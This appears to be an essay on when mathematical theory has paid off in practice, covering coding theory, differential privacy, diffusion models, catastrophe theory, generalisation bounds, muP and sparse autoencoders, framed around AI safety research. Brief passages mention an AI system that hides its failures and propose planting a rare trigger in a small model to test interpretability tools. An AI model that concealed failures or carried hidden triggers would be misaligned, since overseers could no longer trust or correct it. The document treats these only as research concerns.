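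Donoho says isolated experiments had already produced faster scans, but MRI researchers did not know how far to trust the results, and the theorems persuaded some of them to commit to the approach. He had reason to give the theorems plenty of credit, since he was one of the theory's originators and was making the case for mathematics funding to the US Congress. Even so, his account suggests that the theorems mattered mostly by showing that the early successes were not flukes. By 2006 a funder could have seen a real scanner complete a scan in a fifth of the usual time.

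### Low-density parity-check codes

In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that adding the right redundancy to messages lets people send them through a noisy channel with almost no errors, as long as the transmission rate stays below a fixed limit. He showed that codes approaching this limit exist but not how to find them. Engineers spent the next 45 years looking for them, and MIT News reports that practical systems in that period might get only halfway to the limit.

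In his 1960 doctoral thesis, Robert Gallager had described codes that could get much closer. They add parity bits, each recording whether the sum of a few message bits is even or odd. Suppose a parity bit shows that bits 1, 2 and 4 have an even sum. If the decoder is confident that bit 1 is a 1 and bit 4 is a 0, it can also be confident that bit 2 is a 1. The decoder starts with a guess and a degree of confidence for every bit, then keeps updating both using all the parity checks until the guesses settle.

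The method can fail if information travels in a circle. A bit may seem more certain because its neighbours support its value, when that support only reflects information that came from the bit itself. Gallager designed the codes to make short circles of this kind unlikely. He also proved that more complicated classes of these codes could carry information at higher rates, up to Shannon's limit, but he recalls thinking that "you would probably never decode" the most complicated ones. Even his simpler decoder was too demanding for the computers of the 1960s.

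Gallager's codes came back through work on turbo codes, not because theorists reread his thesis. Claude Berrou and Alain Glavieux presented turbo codes in 1993, having developed them largely by trial and error, and their performance came very close to the Shannon limit. As researchers tried to explain how turbo codes worked, they found that Gallager's codes did at least as well. Richardson (2003), in *The renaissance of Gallager's low-density parity-check codes*, says that researchers had largely ignored the codes until then. MacKay and Neal (1996), in *Near Shannon Limit Performance of Low Density Parity Check Codes*, found that they performed substantially better than standard codes and almost as well as turbo codes. In 2003 the satellite television industry chose them for a new broadcasting standard, DVB-S2, and they later came into use in wireless networks and mobile phones.

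In 1960 the decoding procedure was already complete, and the obstacle was the price of computing rather than a gap in the theory. Both were early signs that the codes could become practical. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it grows about 90,000-fold between 1960 and 1993. Someone who expected such growth could have set the thesis aside and retried the codes every ten years.

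### Differential privacy

A statistics office wants to publish facts about a population without exposing anyone in it. Removing names is not enough, because an attacker may be able to identify people by combining the published tables with other information. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that if an office answers too many questions too accurately, an attacker can reconstruct almost the whole database.

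Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith published a definition of adequate protection in 2006. Take any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

One person's data can therefore change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, whatever else an attacker knows. The same four researchers proved that an office can achieve this by adding random noise from a particular distribution. For a simple count, the average size of the noise is 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the published figure is off by ten on average, and one person's data changes no probability by more than about 11%. An error of ten hardly matters in a city of 50,000 but makes the figure useless for a street of twelve people. The privacy losses from separate counts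 also add up, so ten such counts have a total ε of 1.

The US Census Bureau used a version of differential privacy in 2008 for a map of where people live and work. Google built it into the Chrome browser in 2014 to collect usage statistics, and Apple adopted it in 2016. The Bureau then tried to reconstruct individual records from its published tables for 2010, and succeeded well enough that it adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. Some demographers objected that the noise would distort figures for small places, and the state of Alabama sued to stop the Bureau from using the method.

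In this case the earliest sign appeared in the founding paper, which defined a numerical measure of privacy loss and gave a simple way to control it. By 2008 an outside agency had used the idea on real data.

### How the six tests would have judged them

These cases are not about AI, so the safety-decision test has to be loosened to whether an organisation changed how it handled a serious risk. The Census Bureau's decision most clearly passes this test.

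| Case | Key theorem | Usable tool | Wide use | Years from theorem to wide use | First test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting | 1989 | 1995 | By 2003 | 14 | Measurement |
| Compressed sensing | 2004 | 2006 | From 2017 | 13 | Baseline, on test images |
| Parity-check codes | 1960 | 1996 | From 2003 | 43 | Measurement |
| Differential privacy | 2006 | 2008 | From 2014 | 8 | Measurement |

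The wait for practical use depends on which work one counts as the start. Donoho traces some of the geometry behind compressed sensing to two papers from the 1960s, and counting from those would make the wait about 50 years instead of 13.

Gallager's codes would have failed the baseline test for three decades. In 1970, no affordable computer could run his decoder well enough to compete. An engineer choosing a code that year would have been right to reject them, but the same test result would have misled anyone deciding whether the idea had a future. A funder can make this mistake less likely by recording why a method fails. If it fails only because computing is expensive, the funder can name a price at which to test it again. Similarly, a funder who insisted on a useful product within three years would have given up on boosting between 1989 and 1995.

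Compressed sensing is a hard case for the advance-prediction test. The test image was recovered before the theorem existed, so the theorem partly explained a known result. But it also covered signals and sampling patterns that nobody had tried, so researchers could test it on those. A theory that explains an old result may also make new predictions, and it is worth looking for them before dismissing the theory.

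Differential privacy shows that a careless choice of baseline can mislead too. Adding noise to a table always makes it less accurate, so a comparison on accuracy alone will always favour leaving the noise out. Differential privacy does better only when the comparison includes protecting people from attackers with outside information, which older methods could not guarantee. Its greatest strength is that it measures privacy loss, but even this can give false comfort. In 2017 Jun Tang and colleagues examined Apple's software and calculated that it allowed a total privacy loss (ε) of up to 16 per day, though each piece of data had an ε of only 1 or 2. Apple disputed the analysis. An ε of 16 is hardly a limit, because it allows one person's data to change a probability by a factor of nearly nine million.

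In all four cases, people could check the theorem's assumptions or make them true. A scanner operator can sample at random, a code designer decides which bits each check covers, and a statistics office generates its own noise. AdaBoost measures in every round whether the latest rule beats chance. A theorist studying a trained neural network usually has to accept whatever gradient descent produced. Resolution plans to move training practice closer to the assumptions of its proofs, which would recover some of this advantage if developers were willing to change how they train.

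### How far mathematics usually is from use

Four examples cannot show how often mathematics becomes useful. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones studied the question in 2017 using 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. For each article, they counted the fewest citations linking it to a later patent. An article that a patent cites directly is one step away. If no patent cites an article but a one-step article does, it is two steps away, and so on.

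Researchers found that 80% of articles with at least one citation connect to a later patent through a chain of citations, and that 61% of patents connect back to an article. These chains are typically two to four steps long, and mathematics is among the fields furthest from patents. A longer chain usually means a longer wait, because someone has to do and publish the work at each step. If each step took five years, a result four steps away would take 20 years to reach a patent.

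The 80% figure is not a success rate, because it leaves out articles that nobody ever cited, and a citation may be only a passing mention. Taking the shortest path also overstates the connection, because one popular article can link thousands of obscure ones to a patent that made no use of them. But the method also understates practical use, because it misses useful ideas that nobody patents, including much free software and most government statistics.

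Watzinger, Krieger and Schnitzer, who built on the same data, found that patents closer to science are more likely to be either very valuable or nearly worthless, which is consistent with science-based inventions being riskier. This spread makes a few famous successes an especially poor guide to the typical result.

All four cases in this section are here because they worked, so drawing lessons from them risks survivorship bias. For example, if 90% of successful programmes have a working procedure within five years of their main theorem, the value of that sign depends on how many failed programmes have one too. If 80% do, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1 and the sign is nearly worthless. If only 10% do, the ratio is 9 and the sign is excellent. We can estimate only the first percentage from successes. To estimate the rate among failures, someone would have to collect programmes that looked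 promising at the same stage and came to nothing, and few people write histories of those.

The same bias makes the delays look shorter than they are, because some ideas that take longer to reach practical use are not yet on the list. An idea published in 1990 that takes as long as Gallager's did will not come into wide use until 2033.

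## When have ideas borrowed from physics and geometry worked?

Few people write histories of failed programmes, but catastrophe theory failed publicly enough to leave a record. In the 1970s, mathematicians applied a sound geometric theorem to biology and the social sciences, with very little success. Other researchers have borrowed from physics and built working tools. Success depended mostly on whether the method's assumptions held, as it did with boosting and compressed sensing.

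### Spin glasses and logic puzzles

A spin glass is a magnetic material whose atoms behave like tiny magnets, or spins, that point up or down. Some pairs of spins have less energy when they point the same way and others when they point opposite ways, and usually no arrangement gives every pair its lower energy. In 1980 the physicist Giorgio Parisi solved a simplified model of a spin glass by doing algebra on n × n matrices and then letting n shrink to zero. Braunstein and Semerijan (2022), in *The cavity method*, call this "to say the least, a questionable mathematical construction", though mathematicians later proved its predictions correct. Parisi and two colleagues also found another way to get the same answers, called the cavity method. They imagined isolating one spin in a large system, worked out how the rest of the system would influence it, and required the answers for all the spins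 to be consistent.

This method turned out to suit a logic puzzle called satisfiability. The puzzle has N variables, each true or false, and M clauses such as "x or y or not z". The goal is to make every clause true. The puzzle translates exactly into physics if each variable is a spin and the number of violated clauses is the energy. A solution is then a state with zero energy. The cavity method also assumes that a spin's neighbours would hardly affect each other if that spin were absent. When the clauses are random and N is large, this is often a good approximation, because nearly all the loops that connect variables through clauses are long.

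For clauses with three variables, the difficulty depends on the ratio of clauses to variables, M/N. Braunstein, Mézard and Zecchina (2002) describe in *Survey propagation* what the physicists' calculations implied. Below about 3.9 clauses per variable, the solutions form one connected cluster, and simple methods find a solution fairly easily. Between 3.9 and 4.267, solutions still exist but lie in many separate clusters, and methods that change a few variables at a time tend to get stuck. Above 4.267, there is almost never a solution. At the time, mathematicians could prove only that the threshold at 4.267 lay between 3.42 and 4.506. Ding, Sly and Sun (2014) proved in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* that the physicists' method gives the exact threshold when each clause has enough variables, but their proof does not cover clauses with three.

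Survey propagation applies the cavity method to a single puzzle:

1. Take the clause "x or y or z". If other clauses force y and z to be false, x has to be true. The computer records this as a warning on the link from the clause to x.
2. A warning may apply in some clusters of solutions and not in others. The computer therefore stores a "survey" on each link, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the fraction of clusters in which the warning applies.
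3. It calculates each survey from the surveys that reach the clause's other variables, and repeats this across the whole puzzle until the numbers settle.
4. It finds the variable that the surveys push most strongly in one direction, fixes its value, simplifies the puzzle and starts again.
5. Once every survey is zero, the rest of the puzzle is usually easy, and an ordinary search method finishes it.

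Suppose y appears in two other clauses. One requires y to be false in 60% of clusters, and the other requires it to be true in 20%. The algorithm treats these warnings as independent, so the chance that only the first applies is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Both apply with probability 0.12, but no solution can obey both, so the algorithm rules that case out and divides 0.48 by the remaining 0.88 to get about 0.55. If the same numbers hold for z, the survey from the clause to x is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30.

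Braunstein and colleagues tested the algorithm on 50 random puzzles with 100,000 variables and 424,000 clauses, just below the threshold. It solved 22% of them when it fixed 4% of the remaining variables at a time, and all 50 when it fixed 0.125% at a time. A few runs succeeded on puzzles with up to ten million variables. Nobody had proved that the surveys would converge, and *A New Look at Survey Propagation and its Generalizations* reports that researchers still did not fully understand why the method worked so well. *The Backtracking Survey Propagation Algorithm for Solving Random K-SAT Problems* (Marino, Parisi and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2015) describes a later version that can also undo earlier choices. This version solved puzzles with a million variables almost up to the threshold, in time roughly proportional to their size.

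The algorithm's lead over simpler methods is now small. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) compared survey propagation with focused Metropolis search, which repeatedly picks a violated clause and tries changing one of its variables, sometimes accepting a change that makes the solution worse. On puzzles with four variables per clause, the simple search worked up to about 9.8 clauses per variable, and survey propagation without backtracking worked up to 9.7. Marino and colleagues had estimated 9.9 for the backtracking version. The simple search also comes partly from physics, since physicists invented the Metropolis rule to simulate matter.

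Physicists' knowledge of where the hard puzzles lie has also helped check other people's claims. Skenderi and colleagues used it to build a test for neural networks that solve such puzzles. Developers had often presented these networks as better than older methods. The better of two networks solved 67% of the four-variable puzzles known to have a solution, while the simple search solved 95%.

Survey propagation has had much less success outside random puzzles. *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (2024) contrasts random formulas, which methods of this kind solve efficiently, with real-world ones. A formula that describes a computer chip, for example, is highly structured, so its variables can affect each other through many short loops. Belief propagation, a simpler relative, is used much more widely. Braunstein and Semerjian list uses in decoding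 radio signals, sorting data into groups and modelling epidemics. Physicists, AI researchers and coding theorists each discovered its equations independently, and Gallager's decoder for parity-check codes works the same way.

### Thermodynamics and image generators

A generative model produces new examples that resemble its training data, such as new photographs. Its designers used to have to choose between two kinds of probability formula. A simple one, like a bell curve, is easy to calculate with but cannot describe photographs. A more flexible one can describe them, but its probabilities have to add up to 1 over every possible image, and computing that total is usually infeasible.

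Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, avoided the choice by borrowing from the physics of systems that are changing over time. A drop of ink in water loses its shape through a great many small random movements. They treated an image in the same way, adding a little noise at each step:

new image = √(1 − β) × old image + √β × random noise

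If β is 0.01, then after 1,000 steps only about 0.7% of each original pixel value remains, and the result is almost pure noise. The researchers then trained a network to reverse the steps. This is feasible because a mathematical result from 1949 implies that when the steps are small enough, the reverse of adding bell-curve noise is also a bell curve. The network therefore only has to learn the average and spread of each reverse step. To make a new image, the computer starts from random noise and applies the learned steps in sequence.

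The method for training the network also came from physics. It adapts a technique related to the Jarzynski equality, which connects the work done in rapid changes to a difference in energy, to obtain a lower limit on the probability the model assigns to the real data. Training raises this limit. The limit equals that probability if the forward and reverse processes match exactly, as they do when a physical change happens infinitely slowly.

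The 2015 experiments used small problems such as a spiral of points, handwritten digits and tiny photographs. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel trained a network to predict the noise in an image. On the same tiny photographs, it scored 3.17 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, beating nearly all earlier generators. They got their best images by dropping the weights that the probability limit gives to different noise levels, so part of the improvement came from departing from the original derivation. Such models, now called diffusion models, have since become the basis of popular image and video generators.

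This transfer passes the vocabulary check from earlier. If one replaces "diffusion" with "adding noise", the theorem about reversing small steps still applies, and designers can still use it to decide what to build. Its main assumption was also easy to satisfy, because the designers add the noise themselves and can make the steps as small as they like. The result was better engineering, but nothing in the method makes an AI system safer, and it has made convincing fake images much easier to produce.

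### Catastrophe theory

The French mathematician René Thom wanted to describe how gradual causes produce sudden effects. He studied systems that settle where some smooth quantity, such as energy, is at a minimum. As a few outside factors slowly change, that minimum can disappear, and the system then has to jump to another one. Thom's theorem classifies the typical ways this can happen. With at most four outside factors, every typical case near the point where the number of minima changes is a smoothly stretched or bent version of one of seven standard shapes, the "elementary catastrophes".

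The most popular shape, the cusp, has two outside factors, a and b. The system's state x settles at a minimum of

V(x) = x⁴/4 − ax²/2 − bx

Suppose a is 3 and b rises slowly from −3. At first x is negative and changes smoothly. When b reaches 2, the minimum at x = −1 disappears and the state jumps to x = 2. If b then falls, the state does not jump back until b reaches −2. When b is between −2 and 2, the system can be in either of two states, depending on its history.

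Zeeman's 1976 *Scientific American* article, *Catastrophe Theory*, demonstrated this with a cardboard disc and two rubber bands. Moving the end of one band smoothly makes the disc swing round suddenly, and the model works because the disc settles where the bands store the least energy. But Zeeman expected the most important applications to be in biology and the social sciences. He modelled a dog's behaviour using its rage, which he judged by how far its mouth was open, and its fear, which he judged by how flat its ears were. In the model, an angry dog that becomes steadily more frightened will suddenly break off its attack and flee. He used the same shape to describe arguments, self-pity, stock market crashes and the outbreak of war.

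These models lacked most of what the theorem requires. Nobody had identified a quantity that a dog or a government minimises, or shown that two factors were enough to describe its situation. The theorem applies only near one special point, but Zeeman inferred the shape of the dog's entire behaviour surface from the fact that an angry, frightened dog may either attack or flee. Because the theorem allows any smooth stretching, it also cannot predict when a jump will happen without detailed measurements. Even so, according to a popular history published by the National Academies, some enthusiasts thought they would soon be able to predict when the next stock market crash or civil war would happen.

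Zeeman admitted some of these problems, writing that his models of behaviour did not yet explain anything and that brains have rhythmic states that the seven shapes do not cover. He also made at least one testable prediction, that a fish defending its nest should chase an intruder farther from the nest than the point where it would first turn to fight. But anyone who expects animals to be slow to change their behaviour would predict the same without Thom's theorem.

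Sussmann and Zahler (1978), in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, made a similar objection to a model of war, arguing that its catastrophes merely restated the fact that sudden changes happen. They were not neutral judges, since Sussmann (1976) had acknowledged a "neo-positivist, Popperian" bias in an earlier paper, also called *Catastrophe Theory*, and had left out nearly all of Thom's own applied work because of it. A reader who values a theory for organising ideas might be kinder to Thom than Sussmann was. But Zeeman meant his models to predict behaviour, so it was fair to ask whether they did.

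The mathematics of catastrophe theory survived. An encyclopedia entry on *Catastrophe Theory* reports that physicists, engineers and increasingly biologists have used its methods successfully on models with precise data, usually as part of a broader theory of how systems change abruptly. A talk at the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Chaos and Complexity Seminar* included the example of caustics, the bright curves that light forms at the bottom of a cup, for which the minimisation principle is a law of optics.

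### What did thermodynamics do for the steam engine?

Simon and colleagues mention steam engines in their case for a "learning mechanics" of neural networks. Steam engines came more than a century before thermodynamics. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical one in 1712, Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines in 1824, and physicists put thermodynamics into its modern form around 1850.

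In the 1760s James Watt made one of the largest improvements to the steam engine without a general theory of engines. He noticed that Newcomen's design wasted most of its steam by cooling and reheating the cylinder on every stroke, so he added a separate chamber to condense the steam, which cut coal use by more than half. He relied on careful measurements and some knowledge of heat.

Carnot's work eventually showed that the efficiency of any heat engine has a ceiling, which in modern notation is

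1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 150°C and releases it at 40°C can turn at most 26% of the heat into work, however well its builders make it. They could therefore stop looking for a miraculous substitute for steam and concentrate on widening the temperature range and reducing waste. The theory began to affect engine design in the 1850s, when William Rankine turned it into methods that engineers could use and advised the Glasgow engine-builder John Elder, whose ship engines burned much less coal. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's ideal cycle when he designed a new engine. He had to abandon that cycle in practice, but his 1897 engine still reached an efficiency of about 26%, well above the steam engines of the day.

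Boilers became safer through experiments, regulation and the mechanics of materials. Explosions caused by weak or corroded metal, faulty valves and low water had killed thousands of people. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia investigated the causes through experiments funded by the US government. Congress passed a law in 1852 requiring inspections and pressure tests on passenger steamboats, and American engineers published a national boiler code in 1915. The mechanics of materials helped engineers work out how thick boiler walls should be. Thermodynamics contributed much less to safety, and it gave engineers a reason to use hotter steam at higher pressure, which made strong boilers even more necessary.

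The comparison with steam engines therefore gives good support to the hope that a theory of deep learning will improve engineering. It gives weaker support to a programme aimed at safety, because boilers became safer mainly through testing, inspection and law, after many accidents. Supporters of theory-first work can reply that engineers could learn from a boiler explosion and carry on because it was obvious and local, whereas developers would not have that chance with an AI system that hides its failures or causes an irreversible disaster. This is a serious argument, but it relies on a difference between AI and steam engines, so the comparison does not support it.

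### Renormalisation and interpretability

Some researchers now want to borrow renormalisation, the part of physics that explains how the description of a system changes with scale. It helps physicists work out which details they can ignore, just as an engineer can design a bridge without tracking its atoms. Physicists first average over the finest details (coarse-graining), then express what remains in the same form as before (rescaling) so that they can repeat the process.

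A chain of magnets is a simple example. Suppose each magnet influences only its two neighbours, with strength K. Averaging over every second magnet leaves a chain of the same kind with a new strength K′, where

tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

Starting from K = 1, three rounds give strengths of 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11. Magnets that are far apart therefore hardly affect each other. Physicists call a quantity irrelevant if it shrinks as they zoom out, and relevant if it grows.

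In 2025, researchers at Principles of Intelligence published a roadmap for applying this to neural networks. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) develops it into a research agenda. Interpretability tools usually simplify a network, and their users cannot tell how much the discarded details matter. Greenspan and colleagues want a guarantee that changing only these details can alter a chosen behaviour by no more than a stated amount. With such a guarantee, an inspector could examine a manageable number of features and know that nothing dangerous was hidden in the rest.

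The evidence from real networks is suggestive at best. When researchers enlarge a sparse autoencoder, it often finds finer concepts. One feature for "scientist", for example, may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Other measurements show a few directions accounting for much of the variation in a network's activity, while many others each account for a little. Greenspan and colleagues see both patterns as signs that networks organise information by scale. But researchers found these patterns with existing tools and can describe them just as well without renormalisation.

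The two main products are still plans. One is a toy model, trained on artificial data with a known hierarchy, that would show how features combine across scales. The other is a general tool for extracting such a hierarchy from real models. Greenspan and colleagues expect guarantees to hold first in toy models. They warn that these guarantees may weaken in realistic models and that the tool may need too much compute to run on the largest models.

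Unlike the earlier cases, this one lacks a definition of scale. In a magnet, scale is distance, and distant parts usually affect each other only through what lies between them. Greenspan and colleagues list several candidates for networks, including the length of a passage of text and the strength of a pattern in the network's activity, but say that the right one will largely have to be found by experiment. Physicists have much better evidence for renormalisation than for string theory, but that evidence comes from systems where they already knew what scale meant.

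A tool that ranks features by how much they vary could miss rare dangers. Suppose one feature switches on for half of all inputs and another for one in a million. If both have the same strength when active, the common feature has about 250,000 times the variance, so the tool would probably discard the rare one, even though it might trigger a catastrophe. Greenspan and colleagues recognise that a feature can look irrelevant and still have a decisive effect, and they define relevance by the behaviour an inspector cares about, not by variance alone. The inspector then has to know which behaviour to look for. An early test would be to plant a rare trigger in a small model, give the tool to someone who doesn't know what the trigger is, and see whether the tool keeps it.

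## What did deep learning theory deliver to the people who train models?

Theorists spent years trying to prove that large networks would work on data they had not seen, but developers got very little from the proofs. Developers got more from theoretical work on choosing the settings of a model that is too expensive to tune. Research on how networks store concepts falls between the two in usefulness. It led to a popular tool that often performs worse than simpler ones, though AI companies still use it.

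### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The classical bounds depend on how flexible the model is, which the Rademacher complexity, R, measures by how well the model can fit random labels. Each training example is labelled +1 or −1 by a coin toss, and we find the version of the network, among all those it could learn, that matches the most labels. R is the share of labels this version gets right minus the share it gets wrong, averaged over many rounds of coin tosses. R is 0.1 if the best version matches 55% of the labels on average, and 1 if some version can match any labels at all.

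For a task with two possible answers and n training examples, a standard bound is

error on new data ≤ error on training data + R + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n)

This bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the new data come from the same source as the old. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.02, so a model that makes no training errors and has an R of 0.1 will get at most 12% of new cases wrong. If R is 1, the bound is 102%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

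Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary networks can memorise random labels. They took 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, replaced every label with a random one, and trained networks on them. A network with 1.65 million weights learned all 50,000 random labels, but got 9.8% of new photographs right, about the same as guessing. The same network got 86% right when trained on the true labels, with no special measures against memorising. On a dataset of 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95% of the random labels.

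The network and the training method were the same whether the labels were true or random, so a measure of flexibility that depends only on those two things cannot explain why the network generalised in one case and memorised in the other. In *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan writes that the older theory could have survived if networks had failed to learn the random labels, or had needed something like 100 times as many training steps as with the true labels, but they needed only 1.5 to 3.5 times as many.

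Theorists responded with bounds that also depend on the weights a network has after training, since a network trained on true labels might turn out simpler than it had to be. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) tested how two such bounds change with the amount of data. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a five-layer network on m handwritten digits, for different values of m, and stopped each time it had classified 99% of them correctly by a fixed margin. The error on new digits fell roughly as m^(−0.43), while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the network made about a third as many errors, but the bounds became more than six times as large. The bounds behaved better when the network trained on larger batches of examples, but a theory of why networks generalise should hold for small batches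 too.

Nagarajan and Kolter then found a problem with uniform convergence, the method behind nearly all of these bounds. The method requires a model's error on a dataset to be close to its true error for almost every possible dataset and every model that training might produce. They trained a network to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and it did well on new points. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network got all of these wrong, because its learned boundary bulged around each training point. But the moved points follow the same distribution as a fresh random sample, so a uniform bound has to cover them too. It must therefore allow for a gap of nearly 100% between the error on a dataset and the true error, even though the network's true error is small. For a simpler linear classifier, they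 proved that even the tightest possible bound of this kind fails in the same way.

Some bounds do give useful numbers. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed one for a small digit classifier with random noise in its weights. It guaranteed an error of at most about 16%, while the measured error was about 3%. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues later obtained meaningful bounds for language models by compressing the models. Researchers use such bounds mainly to study why large models generalise. For example, Lotfi's group found that larger models are easier to compress and have better bounds.

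Testing a particular model on unseen data takes less work than computing a theoretical bound and gives a much tighter limit on the model's error. With 10,000 unseen examples, a tester can be 95% confident that the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error. Neither method helps if conditions change, as they did for the game-playing agent when researchers moved the coin.

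### Tuning a large model on a small one

Maximal update parametrisation, or muP, is the method behind the learning-rate result mentioned in earlier sections. The main idea can be derived for a single unit in a network with n units per layer. The unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose each input is about 1 in size. Before training, the weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and their sum grows only as √n. Weights about 1/√n in size therefore keep y at about 1 at any network width.

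During training, the terms stop cancelling. Adam, a popular form of gradient descent, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η in the direction that reduces the loss. For the example that the network has just seen, every one of these moves pushes y the same way, so

change in y ≈ η × n

If η is 0.001, one step changes y by about 0.26 in a network 256 units wide and by about 4.1 in one 4,096 units wide. In the wider network, the change is several times larger than y itself and can make training unstable. Dividing η by 16 there brings the change back to about 0.26.

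Developers cannot solve the problem by lowering the learning rate everywhere, because the first layer of a language model would hardly learn at a much lower rate. That layer looks up a list of numbers for each word, so only one of its inputs is active at a time and the changes to its output do not grow with width. muP keeps the first layer's learning rate, divides the later layers' rates by the width, and starts the final layer with smaller weights than usual.

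In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested whether settings tuned on a small model would work on a large one. They compared two ways of searching for settings on a translation task, using equal compute and repeating each search 25 times. One search tuned a model of 40 million weights directly, and the other used muP to transfer settings from a model a tenth of that size. The median scores were close, 35.3 with muP and 35.0 without, but muP was more reliable, with a 25th-percentile score of 35.3 compared with 33.6 for direct tuning. When the researchers copied the small model's settings without muP, training failed.

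Settings tuned on a model with 13 million weights were also used to train BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights, and improved on its published results. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. For a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, tuning on a model with 40 million weights took 7% of the compute of the main training run. The resulting model did better than the original and about as well as one twice its size. However, it also used more precise arithmetic and a different form of attention (the part of the network that relates words to each other), so the improvement may not be due to the tuning alone.

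Yang and Hu had derived muP in 2020 from a theory of infinitely wide networks, so the transfer experiments tested a real prediction. At the time, some researchers assumed that good settings stayed the same at every size, while others tuned each model separately. A small model is useful for tuning only if its best settings are already close to those of a large model while its performance is still much worse, and *Tensor Programs V* does not explain why this happens.

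Later experiments suggest that muP can work partly for reasons its inventors did not emphasise. In *Weight Decay may matter more than µP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2026) found that muP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training a language model. They concluded that transfer then depends mainly on weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights a little at every step. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) tested 16 variants and found that muP's most important difference from ordinary training was its much higher learning rate in the first layer.

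It also does not always produce the best model. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) reports that muP halved the drift in the best learning rate, but the default set-up had a lower loss at all four sizes tested. At the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared muP with a simple formula fitted to experiments on smaller models:

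η = 38.46 × N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

Here N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text. The researchers trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights, and the formula gave clearly better results than muP on both. Since they had developed this way of fitting the formula themselves, the comparison would be worth repeating with muP's supporters tuning muP.

Many developers use muP anyway. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), from an AI chip company, describes an early case in which engineers tuned a model with 40 million weights and transferred the settings to models with up to 2.7 billion. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) calls the method widely adopted for language models and extends it to image generators. For *Toto 2.0* (2026), a family of forecasting models, developers tuned one small model and used its settings for five larger ones. *GQA-μP* (Chickering,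 Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to a memory-saving form of attention. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a large language model whose developers used a related set of scaling rules instead of muP.

Evidence about the leading companies is indirect, because they rarely publish their training methods. Several OpenAI researchers helped write *Tensor Programs V*, and GPT-4's technical report lists it among its references. The code that xAI released for its Grok model contains multipliers of the kind muP uses. The published tests are on much smaller models. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) cites no tests on standard language models with more than 10 billion weights.

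### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers would like to understand a network one unit at a time, but many units respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks represent more concepts than they have units, giving each concept its own pattern of activity across many units. These patterns overlap, which causes errors when several concepts are active together, but such errors are uncommon if most concepts are rarely active.

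Suppose a network has a single number, h, to store two concepts, a and b. It can set h = a − b and treat a positive value as a and a negative value as b. If the concepts are independent and each is active on 10% of inputs, both are active on 1%, and the network makes mistakes only on those. If it stored a alone, it would miss b on 10% of inputs.

In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained toy models to compress five concepts into two numbers and then recover all five. When the concepts were always present, the model kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, the model stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. These experiments showed that a network can store more concepts than it has numbers to hold them, which is called superposition, but researchers still disagree about how heavily larger networks rely on it.

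A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the overlapping concepts. It turns the activity of the first network into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then tries to rebuild the original activity from them. Researchers train it to minimise

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The second term penalises the sparse autoencoder for using many features at once, and λ sets how strongly. Compressed sensing uses a similar sum to find a sparse signal, but in an application such as MRI, the operator already knows how the scanner mixed the image. A sparse autoencoder has to learn the mixture and the concepts together, and nobody has a list of the true concepts to check the result against.

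Sparse autoencoders scaled up quickly. In 2023 Anthropic researchers used them to extract more than 4,000 features from a 512-unit layer in a very small language model. The next year they extracted up to 34 million from Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model bring up the bridge constantly. This was good evidence that at least some features affect behaviour, but it did not show that the method was better than other tools.

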